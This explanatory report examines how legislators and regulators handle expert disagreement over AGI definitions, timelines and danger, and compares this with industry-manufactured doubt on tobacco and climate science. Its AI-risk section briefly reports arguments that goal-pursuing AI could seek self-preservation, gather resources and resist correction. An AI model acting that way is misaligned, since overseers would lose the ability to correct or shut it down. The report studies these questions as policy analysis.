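# How lawmakers and regulators use expert disagreement about artificial general intelligence

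## What experts disagree about and how their views reach lawmakers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Several large AI companies say they intend to build AGI. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be, and lawmakers have drawn on that disagreement since the United States Congress held its first hearing on AI in 2016. Some lawmakers cite it as a reason to wait for better evidence and others as a reason to act before the evidence comes in, so they also argue about how much proof a law needs. Both groups often misdescribe the disagreement, partly because the experts are not all talking about the same thing.

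### Rival definitions

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has collected definitions of AGI going back to 1997. That year Mark Gubrud, writing about nanotechnology and international security, described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI, from "Emerging", roughly equal to an unskilled person, to "Superhuman". Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits.

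The strictest definition of AGI in current use comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts and forecasters who answer questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times what the human costs.

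Suppose a senator asks two witnesses whether AGI exists. One uses DeepMind's scale, which already classes ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", and says yes. The other uses the panel's definition and says it will probably take until about 2050. They may agree on every fact about what the machines can do. Similarly, a legal duty that began "when a company develops AGI" could apply today, in about 25 years, or when an accountant approved a profit figure, depending on the definition.

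In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, gathered about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, at the US Capitol to discuss AGI. According to the group's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), one speaker defined AGI as general cognitive labour that anyone with enough computers can scale up, another as "deception machines" that leave governments in a fog of war, and another as a system that speeds up AI research. Participants mostly wanted to drop the single label and write policy around particular abilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods.

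### Feasibility, timeline and danger

Experts who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about whether anyone can build it (feasibility), when (timeline), and how much harm it would do (danger). The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others.

The main disagreement about feasibility that METR describes is over method. Some researchers think that a few more years of scaling (training with more computing power, data and parameters) will be enough to produce AGI, and others think it needs fundamentally new approaches. A witness's position on this question doesn't determine their view of the danger. One witness may think AGI is close and welcome it, because they expect it to be a tool that does what its owner wants. Another may think it is fifty years away but so dangerous that safety work has to start now. A third could consistently think that present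 methods will never produce AGI and still want strict rules, because they believe the AI already on sale helps people do harm. A legislator who hears this third witness call AGI a fantasy would be wrong to infer that the witness opposes regulation.

AGI and danger are less closely linked than participants in most hearings assume. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI could lead to human extinction. The first, accident or misuse, does not require AGI. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers used an AI system meant for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The second, in which systems pursue goals of their own, usually does assume AGI or superintelligence. The argument is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and that almost any goal gives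 a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A system that can improve itself may become more capable than its makers, and by the time they notice it has the wrong goal, it may be able to resist correction. Critics can reject any of these steps. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom the paper quotes, doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

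Experts can also rate the danger from AI as high without considering AGI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks, from weapons and cyberattacks to inequality and unemployment. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The threshold for "catastrophic" was fairly low, though, since a loss of more than $100 billion was enough.

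Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Individual estimates are even harder to compare because each carries its own conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three from people who work or have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without specifying a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If a lawmaker quoted these as "between 10% and 70%", the range would mean very little.

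### Why experts disagree: Field's survey

Experts differ widely on "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, says it is effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find the reasons for such differences.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The statements came from objections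 that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge. Overall, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Roughly a fifth of respondents or more must have agreed with both of the last two statements. These answers can be consistent, because how soon AGI might arrive is a separate question from how dangerous it might be.

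Field's explanation for the split is unfamiliarity. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and people who knew the safety literature less well worried less. (The paper's abstract has a slip that is easy to repeat: it gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" the idea, when 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. They know the vocabulary and are worried, and a handful of such people can produce a correlation in a sample of 111. It could also be that people who are already worried read the literature and learn the term there. Reading the passages barely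 changed anyone's opinion, which counts against the idea that sceptics just haven't met the arguments, although a five-minute reading is a weak test. The response rate was about 10%, so the percentages should not be taken as the opinion of the whole field.

Field compares scepticism about AI risk to scepticism about climate science. But nothing in the survey suggests manufactured doubt, which is dissent that an interested party produces or promotes to make a well-supported finding look unsettled. The disagreements seem to be sincere ones between people who have different ideas of what AI is.

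### The 2026 panel, and how forecasts have moved

The expert panel is the best recent source on the spread of opinion about timelines. It has about 300 experts, along with superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining these figures gives a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the result. The 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 combines doubts that AGI is feasible with views that it will take longer or that the panel will never agree on it.

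In its next round, the panel estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or passing the best humans. So part of the disagreement about danger is a disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The median forecast for a smaller disaster, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, was 62% by 2050.

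Forecasts have mostly moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys of AI researchers. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2060, and in 2023 by 2047. AI Impacts, the group behind those surveys, defines that as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked a similar-sounding question, when machines could take over every occupation, and that median moved from 2164 to 2116. In 2023 the two wordings produced dates almost seventy years apart, which is a reason to be careful with any single date. The panel's date of 2050 doesn't show that experts have become more cautious since 2023, because both the definition and the people are different.

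Survey results also depend on who answers and, which is easier to miss, when they answer. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reported from the first results that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks, but the researchers had answered in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two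 surveys asked different questions, so they cannot measure a change of mind, but the older one may no longer reflect current opinion.

AI has advanced faster than many of these forecasts predicted. In 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. Both answers predate the mathematics manuscripts, cited by Klainerman, that OpenAI released in October 2026 to show its AI's progress. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3.1 hours. By December the strongest public systems often finished jobs that would take a person a day or more, though "often"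 is a looser test than METR's. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher writes that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that colleagues will say AI surely cannot do soon.

### How expert views enter the record

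Most of what experts say about AGI never enters the official record of a proceeding. When Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, warned in September 2026 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", his words reached the public through the press (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The 2025 Capitol meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker. A statement like *Pacing the Frontier* enters a hearing's record only if a witness cites it or a member asks to insert it.

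In Congress, the committee chair decides whether to hold a hearing, what it is about and whom to invite. By custom, the chair's staff choose most of the witnesses, and the senior member of the minority party gets at least one. House Rule XI and Senate Rule XXVI also let the minority call its own witnesses on at least one day of the hearing, though it seldom uses this right. No rule requires a panel to mirror opinion in the field, so one sceptic among four witnesses can make it look as if a quarter of experts are sceptics, even if the true share is 5% or half.

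Witnesses file written testimony beforehand and then summarise it aloud, usually in five minutes. The written version can run to many pages with citations, and it is normally the better guide to what a witness thinks, because the spoken exchange depends on what members ask. Members can also send written questions afterwards, and the answers go into the record. In the House, witnesses from outside government must disclose federal grants and payments from foreign governments related to the subject. They don't have to list every private source of research money, which matters because AI companies fund so much of the field.

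British select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs or peers who examine policy and government departments, begin by publishing their questions and inviting written evidence from anyone. The committee as a whole then chooses whom to question in person, and the opposition has no separate quota of witnesses. Afterwards the committee publishes a report, and the government normally replies within two months.

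Regulators in the United States gather outside views mostly in writing. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish the proposal, let anyone send written comments, and explain the final rule. This process is called notice and comment. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored significant objections, including technical ones, so dissent has a legal weight that it lacks in a hearing, where senators can ignore a witness. Legally, the substance of the comments matters more than their number. An agency may also issue a request for information, which collects comments without proposing a rule and doesn't require the agency to answer them.

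Committee reports and veto messages also show how lawmakers judged the experts they heard. A committee report goes with a bill to the full chamber and explains the bill's purpose, often with selected testimony. Members who disagree can attach their own views, and judges sometimes consult the report when the text of a law is unclear. In a veto message, a president or governor gives reasons for rejecting a bill. The message doesn't have to follow a hearing or respond to the other side, and whoever signs it decides which experts to mention.

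## Tobacco in Congress, 1953 to 2009

For decades, U.S. cigarette makers told Congress that scientists had not settled whether smoking causes disease. This is the best-documented case of an industry using expert disagreement to hold off regulation, because lawsuits and leaks made millions of pages of company files public. Historians and judges have since compared executives' public statements with what their staff were writing at the time.

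### The plan of 1953

The evidence against cigarettes was substantial by 1953. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces it to 1939, when the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer, and to a 1950 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In that study, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that 96.5% of men with the main types of lung cancer were at least moderately heavy smokers, compared with 73.7% of other male hospital patients. In late 1953 they reported that 44% of the mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar developed skin cancer.

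In December 1953 the heads of the largest cigarette companies met in New York with John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Hill persuaded them to fund research rather than shun it, and to publicize scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, which would keep a controversy going.

On 4 January 1954 the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They claimed there was "no agreement among the authorities" about the cause of lung cancer and no proof that cigarettes were one of the causes. They called their customers' health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known geneticist who had once run the main American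 cancer charity. The committee gave grants to real scientists, but mostly for work on the general biology of disease and seldom for direct tests of whether smoking caused it.

For some years the claim that experts disagreed was true. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), a racketeering case, the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the tobacco companies but found that scientists had not yet reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, though the evidence against smoking grew in those years. The historian Allan Brandt, a government witness at the trial, conceded under cross-examination that some scientists in the 1950s still wanted laboratory evidence, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*. Ronald Fisher, one of the century's most eminent statisticians, rejected the claim that smoking causes cancer. He took consulting fees from British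 tobacco companies, but the money does not seem to have caused his doubts.

Kessler found that before 1964 the companies recognised the growing evidence internally while denying it in public. According to the journalist Richard Kluger, for example, the research director at Philip Morris wrote in a memo of 15 November 1961 that his laboratory had confirmed at least traces in cigarette smoke of 42 compounds scientists had identified as carcinogens.

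### How the Surgeon General chose the 1964 panel

The Public Health Service had taken a position on smoking by July 1957. In *The Truth About Smoking and Cancer* (U.S. News & World Report, 1957), a Service official pointed to "increasing and consistent evidence" against heavy smoking but said the agency's job was to present the facts to doctors and the public; no regulation followed.

In 1962 the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, sought a finding on smoking that the tobacco industry could not dismiss as partisan. He invited health charities, medical bodies, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, to review a list of about 150 scientists. Each group could strike any name without giving a reason, and Terry ruled out anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. He then appointed ten people from those who remained, and about half of the ten smoked. They formed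 a consensus body, a panel that states what experts agree on, what they dispute and how confident they are.

The committee reviewed about 7,000 papers and published its report on 11 January 1964. Its members agreed that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and estimated that the average male smoker's risk was nine to ten times a non-smoker's. The evidence on women was thinner but pointed the same way. They called smoking a hazard serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action" and left others to decide what that should be. The industry had been able to veto any member, so it could hardly call the panel biased, and its witnesses attacked the reasoning instead.

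### The hearings of 1965

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, acted first. In June 1964 it issued a rule that would require packs and advertisements to state that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". A House committee asked the FTC to hold off while Congress studied the subject, and the agency agreed. In the spring of 1965 both chambers held hearings entitled *Cigarette labeling and advertising*. The Senate Commerce Committee met on eight days between 22 March and 2 April, and the House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee met between 6 April and 4 May.

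On the first day the senators heard Darrell Huff, a journalist who had written the bestseller *How to Lie with Statistics*. Huff accused the Surgeon General's committee of "fallacies". He said that large Dutch families have more storks nesting on their roofs, but only because the families live in larger houses. When a senator asked whether he honestly thought the link between smoking and disease was as casual as that, he replied that the two seemed the same to him. According to the historian Robert Proctor, quoted in Andrew Gelman's *Statistics for Cigarette Sellers* (2012), cigarette companies had paid Huff to testify and to ridicule any link between smoking and disease. Huff later worked for the industry on a companion book, *How to Lie with Smoking Statistics*, which was never published.

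Statisticians had already dealt with Huff's valid objection that a correlation can mislead. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce the link between smoking and lung cancer. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers and smoking itself does nothing, some other factor, perhaps a gene or a hormone, must cause the extra cancers. That factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a factor. It would also have to explain why the risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and fell after people quit.

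Bowman Gray, the chairman of R.J. Reynolds, testified on 24 March. The Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation, quotes him opposing the bills outright and predicting "repercussions" throughout the economy. If Congress insisted on a caution notice, Gray wanted it to reflect "the lack of definitive clinical and laboratory scientific evidence". He was arguing about how strong the evidence of harm must be to justify a rule. The Surgeon General's committee had combined population studies with animal experiments and autopsies. Definitive clinical proof would have required a trial in which researchers assigned people to smoke for decades, which no one could ethically run.

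A cancer doctor made a milder version of the argument, telling Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the testimony as a warning for AI regulation but does not name the doctor or identify a sponsor. The doctor may have been sincere, but ten scientists whom the tobacco industry could have vetoed had published that kind of evidence a year earlier.

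Lawyers for the companies ran much of the effort to find and prepare scientists. Two British tobacco officials who toured the American industry in late 1964 reported that a committee of lawyers set its policy on smoking and health, including research. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reprints Kessler's conclusion that lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". She found that the lawyers also sought out friendly witnesses, paid them very large fees and often hid the connection. Her findings cover fifty years, so they don't prove that the industry was paying any particular doctor who spoke for it in 1965. Huff is the clearest case of a paid witness at that year's hearings.

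In February 1964 six cigarette companies publicly pledged $10 million to the American Medical Association for research on smoking. That same month the association told the FTC that warning labels were unnecessary because people already knew the risks.

Congress passed the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act*, which became law on 27 July 1965. From January 1966 every pack had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The act barred federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other health statement on packs or, until July 1969, any health warning in advertising. This blocking of state rules by a national law is called preemption.

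On 13 May 1965, the FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, wrote to the Senate committee's chairman to restate the agency's position on warnings. Congress overrode him, replacing the agency's "may cause death from cancer" with "may be hazardous" and requiring no warning in advertisements. The tobacco companies failed to prevent a label but got nearly everything else they wanted. They later used the label in court as evidence that smokers had known the risk.

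### "Doubt is our product"

With the limits on advertising rules about to expire, the industry went back to Congress in 1969. On 23 April, Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris testified to the House committee on behalf of nearly every American cigarette maker, according to SourceWatch's text of the *Statement of Joseph F. Cullman, 3rd*. That year, someone at the rival company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal proposal that "doubt is our product", because doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

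In a memo to the Tobacco Institute's president on 1 May 1972, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the institute, wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch reproduces the passage from Kessler's opinion.

The strategy only partly worked. The act that followed the 1969 hearings banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television and changed the label to say that smoking "is dangerous", but it also stopped the states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds.

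Tobacco companies also used their opponents' caution. When regulators considered labels listing tar and nicotine, the industry answered that the science had not changed since 1965. It cited Cuyler Hammond of the American Cancer Society, who had told the Senate in August 1967 that researchers were a long way from objective evidence that lower yields reduced harm. Hammond testified honestly, and his caution was justified, since low-tar cigarettes turned out to offer no clear health benefit. Meanwhile, the companies sold them to worried smokers as milder.

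### The 1994 testimony and the 2006 judgment

On 14 April 1994 seven executives, six from cigarette makers and one from a smokeless tobacco maker, testified under oath to a House subcommittee led by Henry Waxman. A member asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive, and each said he believed it was not. The general counsel of Brown & Williamson, one of the cigarette makers, had written in 1963 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Within weeks newspapers were reporting on thousands of pages leaked from the company's files. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury, which is difficult to prove when the testimony is about a belief, but brought no charges.

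The Justice Department instead sued the companies in September 1999, and a trial without a jury began in September 2004, according to its case history, *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. On 17 August 2006, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, Kessler found that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010.

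The penalties were light by comparison. The government had at one point sought $130 billion for a programme to help smokers quit, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Kessler wrote that an earlier appeals court ruling had prevented her from ordering such a payment. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. After years of appeals, the statements ran only in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

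### The 2009 law and the fight over comments

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress granted it on 22 June 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. The new act let the FDA set standards for what cigarettes contain, though it could not remove nicotine entirely. *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* describes how the act also required companies to disclose the contents of their products and their research on health effects, which they had been able to keep private.

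The argument then moved from hearings to written comments. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) examined key comments on flavoured e-cigarettes, which the FDA had proposed in 2014 to regulate. Opponents of regulation were more likely than supporters to rely on sources that had not gone through peer review and that had conflicts of interest. The finding covers one dispute, over a product whose risks were much less certain than those of cigarettes, and a source with a conflict of interest can still be right.

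*Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* describes a similar pattern in 57 submissions to a New Zealand consultation on e-cigarettes. Peer-reviewed work made up 37% of the evidence that industry cited and 64% of the evidence that health organisations cited. But 11 of the 18 tobacco-linked sources that industry cited were peer-reviewed, so peer review doesn't guarantee independence.

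By 2022, when the FDA proposed to ban menthol cigarettes, much of the opposition had stopped arguing about evidence. Villanti, Tomaino and colleagues analysed 246,808 comments on that proposal and a related one in *Public Comments and Federal Rulemaking for Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars* (2026). About 97% of the menthol comments were form letters, and they traced about 46% of those to tobacco companies. Only 3% to 5% of the unique comments dealt with the health evidence, according to Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban*. Even so, in 2024 the health secretary cited the amount of feedback as a reason for taking more time.

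### Four marks of manufactured doubt

The tobacco campaign is the best-known case of manufactured doubt, and in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that it became a model. They write that a small group of scientists, some of whom had worked with the tobacco industry, went on to dispute the evidence on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where fossil fuel companies had an interest in delay. Oreskes and Conway think hostility to regulation drove many of these scientists more than money did. Doubt can therefore be manufactured even when the dissenters are sincere, so the test has to look at the party promoting them. Four features of the tobacco record help to identify a party that is manufacturing doubt.

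Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer indisputably existed by January 1964, when the Surgeon General's committee reported. Five years earlier, Cornfield's calculation had weakened the main objection, that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and cancer. It is less clear that the evidence was already strong when tobacco companies published the Frank Statement in 1954, because independent scientists still disagreed. A rule that treated every call for more research in 1954 as manufactured doubt would have misjudged honest people.

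The tobacco companies' private knowledge contradicted their public claims. The 1961 Philip Morris memo, the 1963 Brown & Williamson note and Kessler's findings about what the companies recognised before 1964 all support this. This contradiction is the most damning of the four and the hardest to detect in time. No senator in 1965 could have read those internal papers, and litigation does not always recover every document. In 2004 Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million after eleven of its executives and officers broke an order to preserve documents.

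Sponsors concealed their role. The main evidence is Kessler's findings on hidden payments to witnesses, and the payment to Huff fits the pattern. The practice extended beyond Washington. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes how the marketing professor Jean Boddewyn put his name to reports in 1983 and 1986 without disclosing his industry ties, and agreed to testify to a New Zealand parliamentary committee for $10,000 plus travel. By contrast, everyone knew whom Gray and Cullman represented, so members could discount their testimony. A senator could also have asked Huff who was paying him. The House's current disclosure rule wouldn't have helped, because it covers money from governments, not companies.

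The tobacco industry's aim was delay. The 1969 proposal and Panzer's memo support this directly, and the industry's conduct after losing in court fits it. Requests for more research are much weaker evidence. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* found that industry responses on e-cigarettes regularly asked the government to commission new studies first, but scientists with no stake in the outcome ask for more studies all the time. Panzer's memo carries more weight because he was telling his own boss what the industry's requests for research were for.

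## Climate science in Congress and at the EPA, 1988 to 2026

In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that man-made warming had begun. No official panel was yet ready to say so. By contrast, when Congress held hearings on cigarette labels in 1965, the Surgeon General's committee had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer.

### Hansen's testimony and the IPCC

On 23 June 1988, during a drought and a heatwave, James Hansen testified to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which ran computer models of the global climate. He told the senators that the Earth was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950 to 1980 average and that a rise this large had about a 1% probability of happening by chance. He was therefore 99% confident that the warming was real, but claimed only "a high degree of confidence"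 that the greenhouse effect had caused it. The next day, the *New York Times* merged the two claims and reported that he was 99% certain the cause was carbon dioxide and other artificial gases. His best-known line, that it was time to "stop waffling so much", comes from remarks to reporters and isn't in the hearing record.

Many climate scientists thought Hansen had gone further than the data allowed, since the climate also varies naturally. When he testified to another Senate panel in May 1989, the White House budget office inserted a passage casting doubt on his model's predictions into his written statement. Hansen warned Senator Al Gore about the change, and Gore asked him about it at the hearing. A federal scientist's written testimony may contain the views of the officials who cleared it.

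Two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own. Scientists nominated by governments and other organisations review the published literature without pay and answer comments from outside experts and officials. Delegates from the member governments, now 195, then go through a short summary line by line and must agree on the wording, though the scientists can refuse any sentence that the full report doesn't support. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia have therefore accepted every line, which makes the summary hard to dismiss as partisan. Surgeon General Luther Terry sought similar protection in 1962 when he let the tobacco lobby strike names from his list of candidates for the advisory committee on smoking.

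The IPCC said in its first report, in 1990, that scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Hansen was ahead of the consensus, and the panel moved towards his view in later reports. In 1995 it found "a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2001 it judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 "very likely". In 2013 it judged it "extremely likely" that human influence as a whole had caused most of the warming, and in 2021 it called human influence on the warming "unequivocal".

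IPCC reports describe certainty on two defined scales. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree. The likelihood scale gives probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The reports normally give a likelihood only when confidence is high. The 2021 report, for example, called it virtually certain that hot extremes had become more frequent over most land since the 1950s, but expressed low confidence in long-term trends in the number of tropical cyclones. Lawmakers can give very different impressions of what scientists know by accurately quoting one finding or the other.

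The IPCC's method has weaknesses. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took the panel's probability terms to mean values much closer to 50% than intended. The 2007 report also wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim the panel withdrew in 2010. Still, the IPCC is the usual model for stating expert agreement on a disputed science, and the International AI Safety Report later adopted the idea for AI.

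### Sceptics at the hearings of the 1990s

While the IPCC was growing more confident, Congress was hearing more from people who disagreed with it. In *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap studied how conservative think tanks worked with a small group of prominent sceptical scientists between 1990 and 1997. Some of these scientists, such as Patrick Michaels and S. Fred Singer, had ties to fossil fuel companies. McCright and Dunlap found that after the Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, the sceptics appeared at congressional hearings much more often than before, and nearly as often as leading mainstream scientists.

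The IPCC strengthened its findings in 1995, so the science had not moved towards the sceptics in those years. The change in committee chairs is the obvious explanation. Republican chairs may have invited sceptics because they already opposed limits on emissions, so the comparison can't show whether the testimony changed any votes.

In 1988 Hansen presented three projections: scenario A, with fast growth in emissions; scenario B, with slower growth; and scenario C, with steep cuts. He considered B the most plausible. When Michaels testified to a House committee in July 1998, he showed only scenario A, compared it with the much smaller warming that had occurred, and concluded that the models had failed. Actual emissions had been closer to scenario B, which had projected temperatures much closer to those observed. A member would have needed to know Hansen's original paper to notice the omission.

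### Three witnesses to one in 2017

On 29 March 2017 the House Science Committee, under its Republican chairman Lamar Smith, held a hearing on climate science and the scientific method. The Republicans called the atmospheric scientist John Christy, the climatologist Judith Curry and Roger Pielke Jr., and the Democrats called the climatologist Michael Mann. Christy argued that climate models had predicted more warming in the tropical atmosphere than satellites had measured. He also wanted Congress to fund "red teams" of scientists to challenge the consensus. Curry said that the IPCC had understated the role of natural variation. Mann complained that he was the only witness from the mainstream and that the other three spoke for a "tiny minority".

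In 2013, John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers published between 1991 and 2011. About two thirds took no position on whether humans were causing global warming. Of the rest, 97% agreed that humans were. A congressional panel with two witnesses on each side would have made scepticism look more than ten times as common as it was among the papers that took a position.

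Counting heads can mislead in the other direction too. The 97% figure applies to the broad claim that humans are causing global warming, which some witnesses whom Mann placed in the minority did not reject. Pielke, a political scientist, accepts the claim and has argued for a carbon tax. He testified that there was little evidence of a long-term increase in hurricanes and floods, and his position on hurricanes was close to the IPCC's. His dispute with Mann was largely about how dangerous climate change is and how scientists should behave in politics. Members of Congress would have learned more about the state of the field by asking each witness which IPCC statements they rejected and why.

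### What Exxon's scientists projected

Historians have compared the oil industry's internal research with its public statements, as they have for tobacco. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), written by academics advising California's governor on AI, describes a 1968 study that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, commissioned from the Stanford Research Institute. The study linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 a Stanford engineer, John Laurmann, told an industry task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". About six months later the institute published a booklet that promoted growth in fossil fuels and played down the risk.

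*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, tests what the company knew about global warming. It compares every warming projection that Exxon's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and journal articles, with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with the observed warming, depending on the test. On average, the scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade. Their projections had an average skill score of 72%, where 100% is a perfect forecast. The projections that Hansen gave the Senate in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

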